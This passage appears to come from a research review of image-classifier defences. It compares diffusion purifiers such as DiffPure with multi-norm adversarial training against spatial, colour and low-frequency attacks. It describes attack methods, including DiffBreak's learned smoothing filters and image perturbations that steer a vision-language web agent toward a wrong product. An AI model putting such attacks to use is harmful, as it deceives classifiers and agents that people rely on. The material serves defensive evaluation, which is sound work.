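A weakness of multi-norm training is that it needs a list of threats. Someone has to know that L1 attacks exist, choose a budget for them and train the classifier against them. DiffPure needed none of this for its L1 score. It still needs a suitable t*, but changing one number is easier than retraining a classifier.

Purifiers also don't require retraining the classifier. Li and colleagues argue that this will matter more as models become too large for adversarial training. The speed of E-AT weakens that argument only for classifiers that are already robust under some norm. When Croce and Hein started from an ordinary ResNet-18, three epochs of E-AT lowered its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6% and gave a union accuracy of 29.8%. After 15 epochs, the figures were 76.0% and 40.0%. DiffPure can go in front of an ordinary classifier and keep clean accuracy above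 90%, but it requires running a diffusion model on every image. Someone who has only an ordinary classifier and cannot retrain it cannot use any of the multi-norm methods.

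## Whether robustness extends to spatial, colour and low-frequency changes

Spatial distortions and colour changes can fall far outside all three norm budgets, so training on those norms does not guarantee robustness to them. Purifiers should have their greatest advantage here, and the main evidence for this was the 55.0% accuracy under StAdv originally reported for DiffPure.

### StAdv with better gradients

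Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, retested DiffPure against L-infinity, L2 and StAdv attacks. They computed exact gradients with checkpointing and ran PGD for 200 steps, with ten noise draws per step, for the two norms. They ran StAdv for 100 steps at a bound of 0.05, as in the original test. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images, but the classifier was a WideResNet-70-16 instead of a ResNet-50, and the L2 budget was 0.5 instead of 1.

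| Defence | Clean images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| PAT-self | 75.6% | 47.1% | 64.1% | 39.7% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 87.5% | 40.6% | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% |

DiffPure's StAdv accuracy is 42 points lower than in the original test. Its L-infinity accuracy at the same t* of 0.125 is 29 points lower, so the original test seems to have overstated spatial robustness more. The classifier may account for some of the 42-point difference, since Li and colleagues saw L-infinity accuracy change by 17 points when they used a different one with DiffPure, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

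DiffPure originally beat PAT-self, the perceptually trained classifier, by 8.6 points on StAdv, but now trails it by 27. It still beats the classifiers trained on a single norm, but only by 8 to 10 points. The upper bound on its union accuracy over the three attacks falls from 55.0% to 12.9%.

The L-infinity result suggests that the attack was sound. An earlier version reported 53.5% for DiffPure, and the published 44.5% is close to the 45.8% that Li and colleagues found with more noise draws. The StAdv result is less certain. The main text doesn't give the number of noise draws averaged in that attack. DiffPure also classifies exactly 66 of 512 images correctly at both noise levels, although Nie and colleagues had found that its StAdv accuracy depends on t*. The match may be a coincidence, or the paper may report one measurement twice.

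Kassis and colleagues also tried StAdv against DiffPure with a majority vote, and report that it failed to produce adversarial images that looked unaltered. This doesn't contradict the 12.9%, because voting also helped DiffPure against L-infinity attacks, but that figure comes from only one group's test with one classifier.

Chen and colleagues offer a general explanation for DiffPure's failures. They observed that when DiffPure was given adversarial examples, the diffusion model's output still showed the right object. Part of the attacker's change survived purification, however, and caused the ordinary classifier to mislabel the image. This explanation would fit StAdv well, since a cat with slightly bent outlines is still a plausible photograph of a cat, so the purifier is unlikely to straighten them.

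### Two diffusion defences that StAdv barely touched

The same experiments include much better spatial results for two other defences that never trained on attacks. The first, likelihood maximisation, is a purifier. It adjusts the image in five small steps to reduce the diffusion model's error in predicting added noise, which should make the image more probable. It then passes the result to the same WideResNet. The second, the diffusion classifier, has no separate classifier at all. It adds noise to the image, asks a diffusion model to predict that noise once for each possible class, and favours the class with the smallest error:

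p(y | x) ∝ exp(−average of w · ‖predicted noise for class y − true noise‖²)

where w is a weight that depends on the noise level.

| Defence | Clean images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood maximisation | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Both together | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

If these results are right, a clean-trained purifier can be almost immune to StAdv, and DiffPure's weakness comes from the particular way it cleans images. There is reason to doubt the results, though, because the attack may not have been working. StAdv did not lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, while L-infinity attacks lowered it by 58 points.

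The purifier's score against StAdv is also hard to explain as purification, because the purifier often can't restore the original picture. Likelihood maximisation can move each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, while StAdv can change values near a sharp edge by much more. The purifier would instead have to disturb the attack just enough to make it harmless, and an attacker who anticipates the disturbance can often get around such a defence.

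The attack used to test likelihood maximisation did not fully account for that defence. Chen and colleagues used BPDA, which they justify with a test in which accuracy was 69.5% under exact gradients and 69.9% under BPDA. But that test used L-infinity attacks on a version with one adjustment step instead of five, and they report no such check for StAdv. Tests with BPDA have greatly overstated the robustness of other purifiers, so the 87.5% needs a stronger test before it can count as evidence of spatial robustness.

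### Colour changes and generated images

Nie and colleagues list colour as a limitation of DiffPure in their conclusion, because current diffusion models cannot handle colour-related corruptions. This is expected, since real photographs come in warm and cool light, with strong and faded colours, and a single picture rarely reveals whether its colours have been changed. If an attacker makes a photograph slightly more yellow, the result may be just as probable as the original. Nothing would then lead even a perfect denoiser, which favours natural images close to its input, to undo the change.

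A purifier may therefore add little protection against recolouring, so robustness depends mostly on the classifier. Many classifiers tolerate a mild tint, but an attacker can search for tints that a classifier doesn't tolerate, and the purifier would tend to leave them in the image.

Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a colour test, attacking defences on ImageNet-100 with four methods that aren't limited by a norm budget. One, Natural Color Fool, gives parts of a picture new but realistic colours. Another produces patch-like patterns, and the remaining two use diffusion models to generate the adversarial images. These generated images challenge the idea behind purification most directly, because a purifier works by making an image look more like something a diffusion model would produce, and they already look that way.

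ADBM slightly outperformed DiffPure and generalised better to these attacks than adversarially trained classifiers did. However, all four attacks were black-box, and DiffPure had already withstood black-box attacks far better than white-box ones under L-infinity. Good results against a black-box recolouring attack therefore don't address Nie and colleagues' concern. Testing it would require an attacker who chooses colours by following gradients through the purifier.

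### Why smooth changes get through

Recolouring is an extreme case of a low-frequency change, one that varies slowly across the picture. Grain, by contrast, is high-frequency.

DiffPure's noise hides smooth and grainy changes equally well when they have the same L2 norm. Its denoiser treats them differently, because natural photographs contain far more low-frequency than high-frequency variation. It tends to treat a broad bright area in a noisy image as part of the scene. Pixel-to-pixel flicker is much more likely to be noise, so the denoiser removes it and fills in plausible detail.

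A simplified denoiser makes this concrete. If images and noise were both Gaussian, the best denoiser would multiply the pattern at each frequency k by

G(k) = S(k) / (S(k) + σ²)

where S(k) is the usual strength of that frequency in photographs and σ² is the noise variance relative to the image. An attacker's change passes through the same filter. The table assumes that S(k) falls with the square of the frequency, as it roughly does in natural photographs, and that pixel values vary with a standard deviation of one fifth of the full range. It uses DiffPure's CIFAR-10 noise schedule. The figures are an illustration, not a published result.

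| Waves across the picture | Share of the change kept at t* = 0.125 | Share kept at t* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 84% |
| 4 | 73% | 25% |
| 8 | 40% | 8% |
| 16 (alternating pixels) | 14% | 2% |

At the usual noise setting, a broad gradient added by an attacker comes through almost unchanged, while most of the finest pattern disappears. Raising the noise enough to remove the gradient also destroys nearly all the photograph's fine detail. Unlike this filter, a real diffusion model can keep a sharp outline that belongs to an object and remove a smooth blotch that doesn't belong in any photograph. But it has the same difficulty removing a smooth change that looks natural.

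Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured how much of a low-frequency change remains after cleaning by real purifiers. They attacked photos on web pages and compared the change's energy (its squared size) before and after cleaning. With a fixed noise level of 0.4 on the diffusion scale, far above DiffPure's usual setting, a median of 62% of the energy remained. With a four-step version of the Divide and Conquer purifier, 91% remained.

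A smooth change, which neighbouring pixels share, can also be larger before anyone notices it. Kassis and colleagues point out that altering pixels sharply relative to their neighbours creates visible inconsistencies, which limits how large the alteration can be. A low-frequency attacker may therefore start with a bigger change and lose less of it in purification.

### A low-frequency attack on DiffPure

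*DiffBreak* (Kassis and colleagues) exploits this weakness with an attack adapted from a method for removing watermarks from images. An ordinary smoothing filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, but this attack learns separate weights for each pixel by gradient descent. It applies several such filters in a row, with windows of different shapes. It also adds a learned change δ to the image before filtering, so that the filters spread each alteration over the surrounding pixels.

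If F is the chain of filters, the attacker minimises

L(F(x + δ)) + c · max(0, d(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05)

L measures how well the defended system still recognises the image, so lowering it makes a wrong label more likely. The distance d is LPIPS. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual attack, the second term penalises only distances above the limit, which is 0.05 here. Kassis and colleagues discard any result that still exceeds that limit.

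The attacker used exact gradients through the purifier, and the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Each test used 256 images.

| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure, clean → attacked | Guided purification, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% → 2.7% | 93.4% → 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2% → 3.1% | 92.2% → 0.4% |
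| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.5% → 0.0% | 73.1% → 0.4% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.0% → 0.0% | 71.9% → 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.3% → 0.0% | 75.0% → 0.4% |

Under L-infinity attacks, the CIFAR-10 voting defence kept 47.7% accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffPure with eight votes kept 29.7% with the WideResNet and 32.8% with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The low-frequency attack removed almost all of that accuracy, so voting and randomness did not protect the purifier against an attacker who could make smooth changes.

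It is less clear how much of this came from smoothness. The attack has no L-infinity or L2 limit, and the main results don't report the size of the successful changes under either norm. They may have been much larger than the usual L2 limits allow, and larger changes do more damage to purifiers at any frequency. Comparing smooth and grainy changes of the same L2 size would separate the effect of smoothness from that of size. Whichever explains the result, the attack's success is evidence against a claim that purifiers resist any inconspicuous attack.

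### Purifiers that kept their accuracy

Wesego and Rooshenas ran the same type of attack on CIFAR-10 in May 2026, using 100 steps and 20 noise draws. A version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model scored 0.0%, as did a purifier that denoises in a single step. AAOpt, which uses a learned model of typical attack changes, scored 85.4%, and TARO combined with AAOpt scored 90.1%.

The two failures support Kassis and colleagues' findings, since zero correct out of 64 images is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 5%. The two successes could mean that purifiers that learned about attacks can resist a type of change that defeats DiffPure completely. But the comparison leaves out TARO without attack data, so we can't tell whether the attack data was responsible. Both successful defences also clean the image by repeated optimisation, which DiffPure does not do.

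The strength of the low-frequency attack is also uncertain, because the main text doesn't say whether it used gradients through the whole cleaning process or the simplified gradient from the paper's main experiments. The simplified gradient made clean-trained TARO look too robust. It barely affected the scores of the two purifiers that stayed robust to the low-frequency attack, but that check used AutoAttack under L-infinity.

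In a second test, Wesego and Rooshenas made low-frequency images against DiffPure and gave them to the other purifiers. DiffPure still scored zero, while AAOpt scored 93.2% and the combined version 94.7%. The combined version scored only 92.6% on clean images in the main experiments, so the transferred attack apparently did it no harm. The attack therefore depended on how DiffPure in particular would transform the image. If the smooth changes fooled the classifier however they were purified, they should have lowered accuracy with the other purifiers too.

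### What the attacker knew

The same distinction helps explain a much more favourable result. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, concluded that purification is highly effective against low- and high-frequency changes. They used a Fourier transform to split each ImageNet photograph into its component waves. The attacker could alter each wave's strength (magnitude) or position (phase), the pixel values directly, or several of these at once.

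They cleaned the attacked images with DiffPure's method at a t* of 0.15. The table gives mean accuracy over five versions of the attack, each run on three sets of 512 images.

| Classifier | Attacked, no purifier | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B | 0.9% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 0.0% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Purification recovered nearly all of the clean-image accuracy. The attacks on two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, are the most relevant here because they mainly changed middle and low frequencies. Recovery was better for these classifiers than for the ResNet-50, where the attacks were mostly high-frequency. So an attack can be low-frequency and still fail against a purifier.

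But the stated objective of Amerehi and Healy's attack includes only the classifier. They created images that fooled the classifier without the purifier and then purified them, so the search didn't favour changes that would survive purification. DiffPure also recovers almost completely from L-infinity attacks made this way, but that result was little guide to its robustness once the attacker used the purifier's gradients.

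The changes were probably small, too. The attack has no fixed budget, but it heavily penalises the L2 difference from the original, which encourages the smallest change that still does harm. Amerehi and Healy had to magnify the changes 20 times to make them visible in print. Attacks on an unprotected classifier can succeed with very small changes, so this procedure was an easy test for the purifier.

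Their comparison with adversarial training has the same problem. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 39.5%, compared with 66.2% for purification. For ViT-B, the scores were 64.3% and 74.6%. But the attacks were designed only for the classifier, so the attacker knew the whole defence when it was an adversarially trained classifier, but not when it included a purifier. A fixed penalty also doesn't ensure that the changes were equally large for both defences.

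In their November 2026 study of AI agents that read screens, Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on the same task. An agent built on a vision-language model saw a web page with five products and had to pick the one requested. The attacker changed each colour value in one wrong product's photo by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. The attacks included low-frequency changes and others designed to survive the resizing and compression that web images often go through.

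| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise outside the main area | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |

The first two purifiers lost 30 points or more when the attacker knew the defence. Even these scores are upper limits. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of attack steps and added a fresh start on a 20-page subset, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell by another 15 points. The purifiers still did much better than JPEG compression, and a strong attacker did not reduce their accuracy to zero, as happened in the *DiffBreak* tests. However, the attack was limited by an L-infinity budget, although one eight times larger than usual, and the task was a choice among five products, so the scores aren't comparable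 with accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

The study also shows that purifiers that choose their noise level by inspecting the image can miss the changes that most need cleaning. One of them, SSNI, estimates how suspicious an image looks and adds more noise if it seems attacked. Low-frequency changes raised this estimate by only about 1%. Across the attacks, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level that did equally well on clean pages kept 75.0%.

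But the low-frequency attacks usually failed after processing if the attacker hadn't prepared them for it. They succeeded on 41 of 60 pages without any defence, but on only two after the photos had been shrunk to half size, compressed and enlarged again. A smooth change can survive processing almost intact and still lose its effect, because that effect on the classifier or agent may depend on small details that processing removes. This fits the results from Wesego and Rooshenas's transferred images and from Amerehi and Healy. Low-frequency changes are dangerous to purifiers mainly when the attacker has optimised them through the purifier.

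### Attacks with no agreed budget

A defender of purification can object that results such as 0% accuracy prove little without an agreed limit on the attack. With enough freedom, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and no defence should still classify it as a cat. An L-infinity budget at least holds every attacker to the same limit.

Researchers have set quite different limits on how much these attacks may change an image. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS threshold of 0.05 from earlier work, which they say showed that changes below it are imperceptible. They did not run a new study with human viewers, which leaves some room for doubt because LPIPS is itself a neural network and the attack is optimised to keep its estimate low. The attack could find changes that people notice more than LPIPS predicts, just as it finds images that a classifier gets wrong.

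Lin and colleagues allowed visible changes and tested whether people could still recognise the product. Two people sorted 200 altered photos and 100 clean ones into classes, and did at least as well on the altered photos. Recognisability is a weaker requirement than invisibility, but it answers the objection about cats and dogs. It also suits the application, since a shopper might not be suspicious of a slightly odd product photo.

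The other part of the objection is that a strong enough perceptual attack may defeat every defence, so such an attack gives no reason to prefer adversarial training. The available results support this. Kassis and colleagues ran their low-frequency attack on an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, and accuracy fell to 0.8%, or two images out of 256. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack had left PAT-self with 2.1%. The two groups used different networks to measure distance, so their distance limits are not equivalent, but neither attack left an adversarially trained classifier with useful accuracy.

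This reply is valid for someone choosing between the two defences, but it doesn't support the claim that purifiers resist any kind of attack. That claim is false if DiffPure scores near zero on inconspicuous changes, whatever its rivals score. The comparison is also incomplete, because Kassis and colleagues did not test perceptual training, classifiers trained on several norms, or purifiers trained on attacks, and some of these might resist the changes better.

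A better comparison would start with a much smaller perceptual limit and raise it gradually. Nobody can tell which defence is strongest at a limit where they all score zero, but they may differ a great deal at smaller limits. People could then judge the images at each limit, which would show whether a defence fails before or after the changes become noticeable.

Testing many kinds of change would also help, because an attack designed around one weakness is a poor test for others. Two possible models are Croce and Hein's eight unseen attacks on trained classifiers and ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark of unforeseen attacks. Running such a suite on a purifier takes a lot of compute, since each attack has to follow gradients through the purifier to be a fair test. At the settings Li and colleagues used for their norm attacks, eight kinds of change would take 32,000 passes through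 the purifier for every image.
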